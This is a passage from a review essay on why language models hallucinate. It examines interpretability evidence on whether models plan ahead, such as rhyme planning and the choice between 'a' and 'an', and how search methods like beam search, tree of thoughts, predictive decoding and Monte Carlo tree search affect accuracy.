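The same pattern appears with factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b trying to recall when a researcher received an honour. With more reasoning but no new information, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and invented details to support the date, which was wrong.

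### Lack of lookahead or a habit of answering first

The snowballing study contains clear examples of the third premise, because a prime has no true factorisation. This explains the false factorisation but not the false "No" before it. As with the seahorse emoji, a user who asked for a one-word answer would still have received a hallucination.

The fourth premise holds for most of the tested models that answered without reasoning. But adding "Wait" removed most of the blind spot Tsui measured, even though it gives a model no new facts and no way to delete text. The failure to retract errors therefore seems to come more from training on polished text than from writing left to right.

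The evidence on the second premise is less clear. GPT-4 did generate its first word without adequately accounting for whether it could support that answer. The step-by-step prompt was enough to stop GPT-4 from answering first, but it also gave the model many more passes through its layers before it had to answer. The improvement therefore cannot show whether the errors came from answering first or from having too little computation beforehand.

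A cleaner test would use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, require the answer first, and vary only the number of steps needed to find it. If errors increased with the number of steps, the likely cause would be too little computation before the first word. If one-step questions produced just as many errors, missing knowledge or a bias towards one answer would be more likely. Zhang and colleagues could not make this comparison with their flight questions because every question used a map of the same shape.

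## Evidence from inside models on planning and early commitment

A model's text does not show what the model had worked out when it chose its first word. GPT-4 may have written "No" about 9677 after looking ahead badly, or without looking ahead at all. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers read and alter the numbers inside a model while it writes. Most study rhymes and grammar, where a later word constrains earlier ones and a program can check the result.

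### Reading a state and changing it

Yang and Jia used probing to study retractions. In this method, researchers collect a model's internal states at many tokens and train a classifier to predict something from them, such as the word the model will write five tokens later. If the classifier does better than guessing on new texts, the states contain information about that word.

However, the model may not use the information that a probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many later numbers from the model's state at "4", but the model only has to add two each time. A probe can also work out the answer itself. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for traces of a route that a model had not chosen, and realised that a probe could find that route by identifying the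 chosen one and ruling it out. Sion also warns that when a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot read.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal state at a given position affects its output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the state at one position from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. Suppose the first prompt is a line of verse ending in "fear" and the second is a line ending in "fright". If the second run now produces a rhyme for "fear", the copied state caused the change. A related method, steering, adds a chosen direction to the state instead of replacing it.

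Hanna and Ameisen use the term latent planning only when an internal representation of a later word meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: it causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

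Backward planning matters more than forward planning for the left-to-right explanation. A model with only forward planning selects an ending in advance but does not use it to choose the words that come before, so it can still write an opening that the ending does not fit.

### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to express Haiku's computations in terms of features, components that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features led to which words.

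Researchers gave Claude Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, picking a rhyme only at the end of the line.

The researchers tested whether these features mattered by altering them. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word, but only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", several words earlier, by activating features that prepare a comparison. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku wrote a different lead-up that suited "habit". These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

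Lindsey and colleagues then added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "There once was a bot named Claude", and with "green" added, Haiku continued "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word.

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers insert. How often Haiku forms a plan on its own is less certain. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether Haiku improvised the rest or their tools missed the plan. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases.

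Anthropic found the same plan in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network to describe an internal state in words and another to turn the description back into a state. The description of Opus's state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into states, and steered Opus with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, for example to "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can include invented details, so the change in the rhyme is better evidence of a plan than the description is.

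### "An" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simpler test of planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". If it writes "a", "accountant" no longer fits as the next word, but "bookkeeper" does.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on such sentences. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so for "an". The two smallest models never wrote "an", and the middle two wrote it some of the time.

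In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off lowered the probability of a correct "an". Amplifying them fivefold in sentences that a model had got wrong raised that probability sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller models therefore had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and seems to be the default.

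Another set of sentences required a choice between "is" and "are", as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next words should be "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but often chose the wrong verb, producing text like "there are 1 dog". This matches the second premise of the left-to-right explanation, because the number did not affect the choice of verb in time. After the wrong verb, however, these models kept the true number and broke the grammar, whereas the fourth premise would predict a fluent sentence with a false number.

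### Rhymes in open models

Planning a whole line is harder, and Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in the same models. They had each model complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line moved the larger models to a chosen new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so these models did some forward planning.

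To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from each second line and had the model, still steered toward the new rhyme, fill it in. The model produced the new rhyme equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered version or the original. Steering had changed the earlier words, but they did not lead into the new rhyme any better. In most couplets, the larger models seemed to start the second line with little planning, detect that the line was about to end, and then look back to the first line for the sound. The exceptions were short stock phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could be active a few words early and lead the model to write "in the night".

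*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares probing and patching in 14 models from three families. In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, about eight tokens before it appeared. Ma and Rui then patched states between pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states at every layer.

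| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information that the probes had found at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break, mostly through five attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions. All the other models kept using the last word itself to determine the rhyme. Their state at the line break probably contained the rhyme because that position also attends to the last word, but nothing later depended on it.

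Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the 67% figure is rough, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be due to chance. Model size alone doesn't explain the contrast, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

Studies of smaller models mostly found that they improvise verse rather than plan it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when the state was left alone. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not a refutation of it.

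Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. But the same model sometimes planned when writing code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires an extra instruction containing the index 1. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model had therefore written the comma because of what had to come after it. It switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

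### Different definitions of planning

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are much more positive, describing implicit planning as universal after finding it in all 23 open models they tested (1 to 32 billion parameters). They steered each model with the average difference between its internal states on lines that rhymed one way and lines that rhymed another.

Maar and colleagues' measurements largely agree with those of Ma and Rui. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B. The two groups disagree about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues think a representation of the rhyme at the last word can be a plan, while Ma and Rui look for one at the line break, after the rhyme word and before the new line.

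The stricter definition is better at separating planning from improvisation. Replacing the model's state at "fright" with one for "fear" in effect changes the word that the model must rhyme with. A model that did not use the earlier word until it had to produce the rhyme would also switch to a rhyme for "fear", so the switch alone does not show planning.

Maar and colleagues have other evidence for backward planning, though. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill in the ending. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", with "trick" removed. The models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, even without the line that set the rhyme, so some of the earlier words must have suited the ending. Steering also changed those earlier words, as when Gemma-2-9B's "Soaring above where true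 joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Hanna and Ameisen's test was more demanding in one respect. They tested whether steering made the line fit the new rhyme better than the original line did, while Maar and colleagues mainly tested whether the fit was better than chance. The two groups also found their steering directions differently, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme could therefore show up in one test but not the other.

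The same difference in standards explains the results for "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered models at the question mark toward an answer such as "heart" or "eye", and in all 23 models the balance between "a" and "an" shifted toward the article that fit the answer. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model chose the right article, and only their largest model did so reliably. The coming noun can influence a small model's choice of article even if the model still usually writes the wrong one.

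### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving something useful behind

Even when an early state helps with a later word, the model may not have computed it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current token that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

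In ordinary training, an error at a late token adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions it drew on. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustments to earlier positions, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. They called the resulting models myopic. If ordinary models relied heavily on pre-caching, which means preparing information at one position to help predict later tokens, myopic models should do much worse.

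On an artificial task, ordinary transformers learned to do work in advance. At random moments, the model had to add up a function's values for its previous ten inputs, which was too much to compute all at once. The ordinary transformers computed each value as the input arrived and had almost no error. The myopic transformers did little better than a model that always answered zero.

On natural text, the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the myopic model gave the true next token about 11% less probability on geometric average. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier states came from breadcrumbs. But the gap grew with model size in tests up to 2.8 billion parameters, and current models are far larger.

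Pre-caching is also weaker than backward planning, because a model may store information for later use without that information affecting the word it is currently generating.

Ma and Rui's probes suggest that exact words are rarely fixed far ahead in ordinary prose. On general web text, books and other documents, the probes became less accurate with each additional token ahead. At eight tokens, they did no better than guessing from word frequencies, though in verse they could predict rhymes at about that distance. A model could still represent the general point of a sentence without having fixed its wording.

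### When true and false answers diverge

None of these experiments concerns hallucination directly, but in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) studied when a model commits to a false answer. The study used 61 prompts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Some prompts were factual questions, some contained false premises, and others mentioned things that do not exist, such as the "Edict of Valstrom". Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two true answers and at least two false ones.

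The true and false answers start from the same prompt, so the model's state is identical until sampling picks a first token. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, the next-token predictions for true and false answers differed clearly as soon as the model had written that token. For example, given the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model correctly answered "Naypyidaw" in 3 of 20 samples and gave a false answer, such as "Yangon", in the other 17.

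That looks like very early commitment, but any two different first words can change what comes next, so the measure would also pick up differences that don't commit the model to a claim. For Myanmar, the first word is already the answer, so a harmless opening has not led the model into a falsehood. The prompt "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe" comes closer to forcing a false continuation, because its premise is false. Yet Akarlar's examples of a true and a false continuation both begin with "it". The false one keeps the premise, while the true one adds that the Amazon does not flow through Europe.

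Akarlar then patched states between true and false runs of the same prompt. Putting a state from a false run into a true one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials. Putting a state from a true run into a false one corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is like a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Each of these figures is the best result from 28 layers, with 24 trials per layer. Averaged over all layers, patching corrupted 68.5% of true runs and repaired 16.0% of false ones. The study also repeated the intervention at layer 20, just after the first token, in three sets of trials, and the results show how much chance affects the figures.

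| Set of trials | True runs corrupted | False runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 87.5% | 20.8% |
| Comparing positions in the answer | 58–67% | 29.2% |
| Comparing how long the patch lasts | 58.3% | 12.5% |

Corruption was easier than repair every time, but this may reflect what the model tends to write. When Akarlar had the model answer the prompts again without any patching, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. The best repair rate is above this baseline, which is a suitable one for repair. For corruption, the baseline should be how often a fresh answer is false. Akarlar reports no such control, but in the study's counts for the 27 prompts, 55% of ordinary samples were false and 32% were true. If a patch merely disturbed a true run enough for the model to choose its answer again, the new answer would often be false. The average corruption rate of 68.5% is not far above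 the 55% of ordinary samples that were false.

Another result from the study suggests that hallucination has causes that are present before the model writes anything. A probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt predicted how often it would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and actual rates. The correlation was weak or absent within each type of prompt, so the probe was mostly detecting the type of question. Nine of the 22 prompts about invented things produced false answers in every sample, regardless of which first token the model drew.

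The study has one author, uses one small model and bases each patching figure on eight prompts, so it is best read as a suggestion to test elsewhere. It does show that the ordinary risk of sampling a wrong token applies to the first token. For Myanmar, greedy decoding would probably still pick the wrong city.

### What planning does to the second premise

The second premise is false if it means that models never take the ending into account when they choose a token. Haiku chose "like" partly because it was going to write "rabbit" later, and Gemma-2-2B wrote a comma because it was going to write a "1". LeCun's claim that language models "can't plan their answer" is too strong for the same reason.

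In these planning experiments, lookahead is uneven across tasks, often covers only a few words, and tends to improve with model size within a family. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn it late because it is demanding and because teacher forcing supplies the right "an" whether or not the model would have written it. They expect models to face more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where they have to continue from their own choices. Apart from the two Claude models, the experiments tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

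Some evidence also suggests that models keep track of paths they do not take. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a study of small trained models, reports that on short path-finding problems a model's state held 7.6 times as much information about a correct but unchosen branch as about an unrelated decoy. On longer problems, the ratio fell to 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. This information could help a model avoid dead ends, but the comparison does not show whether the model used it.

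Planning a word is also different from checking a claim. Planning a rhyme or choosing between "a" and "an" depends on a single later word, which the model can often guess at once, but to begin correctly with "Yes" or "No", a model may need to work out the whole argument first. The rhyme experiments don't show that a model checks whether an opening can be completed truthfully. The closest thing to such a check is a circuit in Claude that recognises familiar names, which a later section covers.

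A model can also plan toward a falsehood. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models given a hint toward a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. The model must have represented the answer before it wrote the reasoning, so it planned backward from an error. Better lookahead of this kind would make the false answer more coherent without making it true.

A more direct test would apply these methods to questions like whether 9677 is prime. If researchers found a representation of "13 × 745" before the model wrote "No", and removing it changed that first word, the model would have planned its false reason before answering. If the representation appeared only after "No", the model would have answered first and produced the reason afterwards, as in the left-to-right explanation.

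## Searching over several continuations

If a model picks tokens without looking far enough ahead, a separate search program can compensate. The program has the model generate several continuations, compares them and keeps the best, so an opening that leads to a poor continuation uses some computation but need not reach the user. Because the model itself is unchanged, search is a useful test of the left-to-right explanation. If early commitment causes most hallucination, trying several openings before choosing one should remove most of it.

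### Beam search

The simplest method, beam search, keeps a fixed number *b* of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible next token, computes the total probability of each result and keeps the *b* most probable. With *b* = 1, this is greedy choice. In the first section's example with tokens A and B, beam search with *b* = 2 keeps B for one more step and finds the more probable text that greedy choice missed.

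The most probable text may still be false. When it is, as in the earlier seahorse emoji example, a wide beam returns the falsehood more reliably than sampling does. Probability is a better guide to correctness in mathematics. In *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B solve problems by writing short programs. Beam search raised its accuracy by about seven percentage points on school word problems and five on competition problems, but used 64 times as much computation.

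The texts in a beam also tend to resemble one another. On a set of coding tasks, beam search raised Llama's success rate on a single try from 44.3% to 53.5%. But with ten tries per task, the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 72.1% to 70.1% for Llama and from 66.5% to 50.0% for DeepSeek Coder.

Ma and colleagues also measured how often greedy choice misses a more probable solution. Their "myopic gap" is the difference in probability between the most probable text their searches found and the greedy text. On the school problems, the gap exceeded 0.01 for 76.5% of Llama's wrong answers and 57.3% of its right ones. They read this as a sign that the model plans poorly, but greedy choice can leave such a gap even with a perfect predictor. The gap was also common among correct answers, so it explains at most some of the errors.

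### Tree of thoughts

When the important choices in a text come once per line, comparing candidates after every token wastes computation. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) searches over larger units, called thoughts, and ranks partial solutions by the model's own estimate of how promising they are instead of by their probability.

1. The researcher decides what counts as one step, such as an equation or a crossword word.
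2. The model proposes several possible next steps from the current partial solution.
3. In separate calls, the model rates each resulting partial solution.
4. The program keeps the best few and repeats from step 2, or follows the best one and backtracks when the rating falls too low.

Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. Three of the possible first moves are these:

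| First move | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", partly by trying a few combinations and partly by checking whether the numbers are too small or too large. It rates each set three times. If it correctly rates 10, 13, 13 as impossible, the program drops that branch. From 4, 4, 10, the model might then propose 4 + 4 = 8 and 10 − 4 = 6. The first leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24. The second leaves 4 and 6, and the last step is 4 × 6 = 24.

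A model that writes straight through has no such protection. Once it has written "4 + 9 = 13", it can only miss the target or write a false equation to reach it, as the Countdown models did. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first equation, or in effect after the first three words. This is some of the clearest evidence for the third premise, that models write themselves into dead ends.

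### The original trials and current models

Yao and colleagues ran their trials in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

| Method, with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 corrections | 27% |
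| Direct answer, best of 100 | 33% |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 1 candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 5 | 74% |

The methods in the correction and best-of-100 rows used a program that checked whether an equation was right, but tree of thoughts did better without that help. Extra text does not explain the difference, because tree of thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, against 6,700 for 100 chains of thought. It cost more ($0.74 against $0.47) and used about 80 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought.

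The second task was solving five-by-five crosswords. The program followed the most promising word and backtracked when the model judged that a remaining clue had become impossible to fill. GPT-4 got 60% of the words right this way, compared with 15.6% with a chain of thought. It completed 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% of the words right.

In the third task, GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs that ended in four given, unrelated sentences. It drafted five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the researchers compared passages written with this search and with chain-of-thought prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred the search passage in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. Letting GPT-4 revise a finished passage instead of searching helped about as much. Revision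 raised the coherence score from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for search.

Later search methods did better on the Game of 24. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved up to 98% of the puzzles while exploring far fewer partial solutions.

Some newer models can solve most of these puzzles without outside search. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, June 2025) tested reasoning models on its own selection of puzzles and did not let them run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76%, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) later gave the original 100 puzzles to a range of newer models with a direct prompt, and the scores ran from 0 to 95.9%. It also applied ten different strategies, including tree of thoughts, to the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, and the best strategy solved 21.3%. On this puzzle,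 using a better model now improves results more than using a better search method. Reasoning models can try and abandon moves within their own text, which the next section covers.

### Simulating the future before each step

Tree of thoughts asks the model for an opinion about a partial solution. Predictive decoding, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, has the model write out what would come next and rates that. The chance of taking a step *a* becomes

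*p*(*a*) ∝ P(*a* | prefix) · exp(*F*(*a*) / τ)

where *F*(*a*) is the average probability that the model gives to *a* together with the simulated steps after it, and τ controls how much the simulated future counts. To apply the formula, the program samples *K* continuations, each a few steps long, and gives continuation *k* the weight *w*ₖ = exp(Pₖ / τ), where Pₖ is its probability. It draws one continuation at random in proportion to these weights, keeps only the first step, and starts again from there.

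In one example, an agent in a simulated household has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. Writing one step at a time, the model has the agent pick up a mobile phone, after which it cannot pick up the clock. When the model simulates futures first, it gives a score of 0.45 to picking up the phone, 0.45 to picking up a keychain and 0.91 to walking to the second table. The program then chooses the second table 98% of the time if τ is 0.1, but only 44% of the time if τ is 1.

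The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the two sets of mathematics problems, with computation relative to writing one answer.

| Method | School problems | Competition problems | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.3% | 29.7% | 1 |
| Most common of 8 answers | 80.9% | 31.8% | 8 |
| Beam search | 78.4% | 34.4% | 64 |
| Predictive decoding | 78.5% | 34.0% | 22 |

Predictive decoding matched beam search while using a third of the computation. Its gains were larger on household tasks, where a wrong action can be hard to undo. With predictive decoding, Llama-3.1-70B completed 44.0% of these tasks, up from 19.4%.

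Running the simulations further ahead helps much only on some tasks. In the coding tests, the score rose from 45.1% with one simulated step to 57.3% with six, so distant consequences evidently mattered. On the school problems, it rose from 77.0% to 78.5%, and most of the improvement came from sampling several candidates and favouring the probable ones.

Simulating future steps can also expose an error that is hard to detect when the model makes it. On the school problems, Llama scored the first wrong step in a solution about the same as a correct step, and the score fell clearly only a few steps later. In the household tasks, showing GPT-3.5 three future steps raised the correlation between its ratings and human ratings from 0.13 to 0.29. On the school problems, however, the same correlation for Llama fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38.

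### Value functions and Monte Carlo tree search

The *F* in the formula measures how probable a future is, but a program can replace it with a value function, which estimates from an unfinished text how good the finished one will be. Computing Blondel and colleagues' exact value *V* requires summing over every possible ending. A learned value function is trained to estimate a quantity of that kind.

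Monte Carlo tree search uses such estimates to decide where to spend its effort. It repeats four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the current text, follow the most promising branches to the edge of the part explored so far.
2. Expansion: add several possible next tokens or steps there.
3. Evaluation: finish the text and score it, or estimate the score with a value function.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the average score of every branch on the way.

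In the selection stage, the program picks the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · P · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the branch's average score so far, P its probability according to the language model, *n* the number of earlier visits to it, *N* the number of visits to the point where it splits off, and *c* a constant. The second term is large for branches that the model finds likely but the program has rarely tried. After a set number of rounds, the program commits to the most visited branch and begins again from there.

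Ma and colleagues compared several ways of using one value function to help Llama-3-8B solve the school problems. The value function was Math-Shepherd, a separate model that scores steps in mathematical solutions.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no scoring | 70.4% | 1 |
| Best-scored of 8 finished answers | 85.9% | 8 |
| Tree of thoughts | 82.0% | 15 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 85.5% | 64 |
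| Predictive decoding | 87.9% | 33 |
| Predictive decoding, more samples | 89.9% | 64 |

Writing eight complete answers and picking the best was as accurate as Monte Carlo tree search and used an eighth of the computation. Most of the gain therefore came from judging the answers well rather than from steering the text as the model wrote it. Early commitment could still be a cause of the errors, because starting afresh eight times also gives the model a way out of a bad opening, but the remedy can be very simple. Predictive decoding added up to four points more, and Ma and colleagues found that picking among finished answers stopped improving as they used more computation.

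### Search and factual errors

Search seems to help less with factual questions, which often require outside knowledge, than with mathematics problems and puzzles, which contain everything needed to solve them. When Yao and colleagues tried a simple version of tree of thoughts on 100 questions from StrategyQA, which require general knowledge and some inference, GPT-4 scored 83%, compared with 82% using a chain of thought. They attribute the remaining errors to missing knowledge.

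Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, aimed search directly at hallucination. They gave a model a reference text *k* and looked for a reply *y* to the request *x* that was both likely and supported by the text:

P(*y* | *x*, supported by *k*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*) · *f*(*y*, *k*)

Here *f* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that *k* supports *y*. Guiding single tokens requires this estimate for unfinished replies too. Citing the snowballing study, Choi and colleagues trained the classifier to find the first hallucinated token and mark every later token as bad. They made many of the training examples by cutting a good reply at a random point and having a model continue it from the wrong reference text. They then used the classifier as the value function in Monte Carlo tree search.

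The language model was Google's Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, search raised an automatic score for support by the reference text from 75.7 to 91.8 out of 100, though the score for natural-sounding language fell from 71.7 to 62.3. Human raters, including two of the researchers, also found the replies better supported, scoring them 2.37 out of 3 with search and 1.95 without. ChatGPT scored 2.62 without search.

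One further experiment bears directly on commitment. Choi and colleagues guided only the first few tokens and let the model finish the reply alone.

| Tokens guided | Support by the reference text | Similarity to the reference text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 48.2 |
| 10 | 86.4 | 48.1 |
| 16 | 90.0 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 91.8 | 51.9 |

Guiding the first five tokens gave more than 60% of the full improvement. The left-to-right explanation predicts this, since a good opening should make a truthful ending easier. However, replies with a guided opening also stayed much closer to the wording of the reference text (last column), so the first five tokens may have started the model copying.

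The tree search also contributed less than the classifier. When the program used the classifier only to re-rank the next token, without exploring further, the support score was already 87.9. With an older kind of classifier, the score was 83.5 without tree search and 83.9 with it.

A correct reference text was available for every reply, so the experiment concerns faithfulness to a document. Choi and colleagues warn that a false document would probably lead to false replies. More recently, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that combine tree search with retrieved documents, and *Token-Guard* (2026) builds self-checking into the choice of tokens.

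### The problem of the judge

Every search needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. This is easy in the Game of 24. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses an ordinary algebra program to simplify the expression and compare the result with 24. Potatmitis and colleagues found that replacing the model's ratings with a true check made all three search methods they tested more accurate and more consistent.

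Even a weak model can judge steps in this puzzle fairly well. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose the steps and varied the judge. Tree of thoughts solved 76% of the 100 puzzles for $159.87 with GPT-4 as judge, and 72% for $33.53 with GPT-3.5. A judge that chose at random made the results much worse. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 judged them, only 38% were solved, so finding good moves was harder than judging them.

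Judging factual answers is another matter. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its own answers to five kinds of question were correct.

| Questions | Correct answers it approved | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| University mathematics (TheoremQA) | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 98.7% | 6.0% |
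| Facts from several articles (HotpotQA) | 99.4% | 2.9% |

These rates imply that about 55% of GPT-4's answers to the competition problems were correct, compared with 67% of the answers it approved. On HotpotQA, the corresponding figures are 66.9% and 67.4%, so a search that discarded every answer GPT-4 rejected would have raised the share of correct answers by only half a percentage point.

GPT-4 was far better at rejecting its own false claims in Zhang and colleagues' snowballing study than in Wang and colleagues' study, probably because Zhang's team asked about one claim at a time, while Wang's asked about a whole answer. A search might therefore get more accurate judgments from the same model by splitting answers into separate claims and checking each one. It would still miss false claims that the model judges to be true when asked about them separately.

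In one crossword puzzle, the writer and the judge shared a mistake. The solution included "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". A judge that makes this mistake will reject the correct board. When Yao and colleagues stopped discarding boards that GPT-4 rated as impossible, the search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, three of which it had missed before. But it got fewer words right overall, because it spent more of its 100 steps on hopeless boards.

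For factual questions, then, search needs a source outside the model to check claims, such as a document, a database or a program. Much of the benefit may come from that source rather than from the search, so a model given the right document before answering may not need to search over several continuations.

### Voting at equal cost

Search uses many times more computation than generating a single answer, so a fair comparison is with other methods that use as much. The usual one is voting, in which the model answers the question many times independently and the program returns the most common answer.

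With up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, Wang and colleagues found that voting usually beat two more elaborate strategies, except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well. In one strategy, several copies of a model debate the answer. In the other, called Reflexion, a model criticises its attempt and tries again. The copies' answers became more alike with every round of debate, so they could settle on the same mistake. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when a perfect judge identified the correct attempts, but lost to it when GPT-4 was the judge.

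Tree of thoughts with GPT-4 was the main case in which search beat voting with the same amount of computation. On the Game of 24, voting soon stopped improving because correct solutions were too rare among the samples to win the vote. With GPT-3.5, voting did better than tree of thoughts. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, voting over eight answers beat predictive decoding on the school problems with about a third of the computation, but did worse on the harder competition problems.

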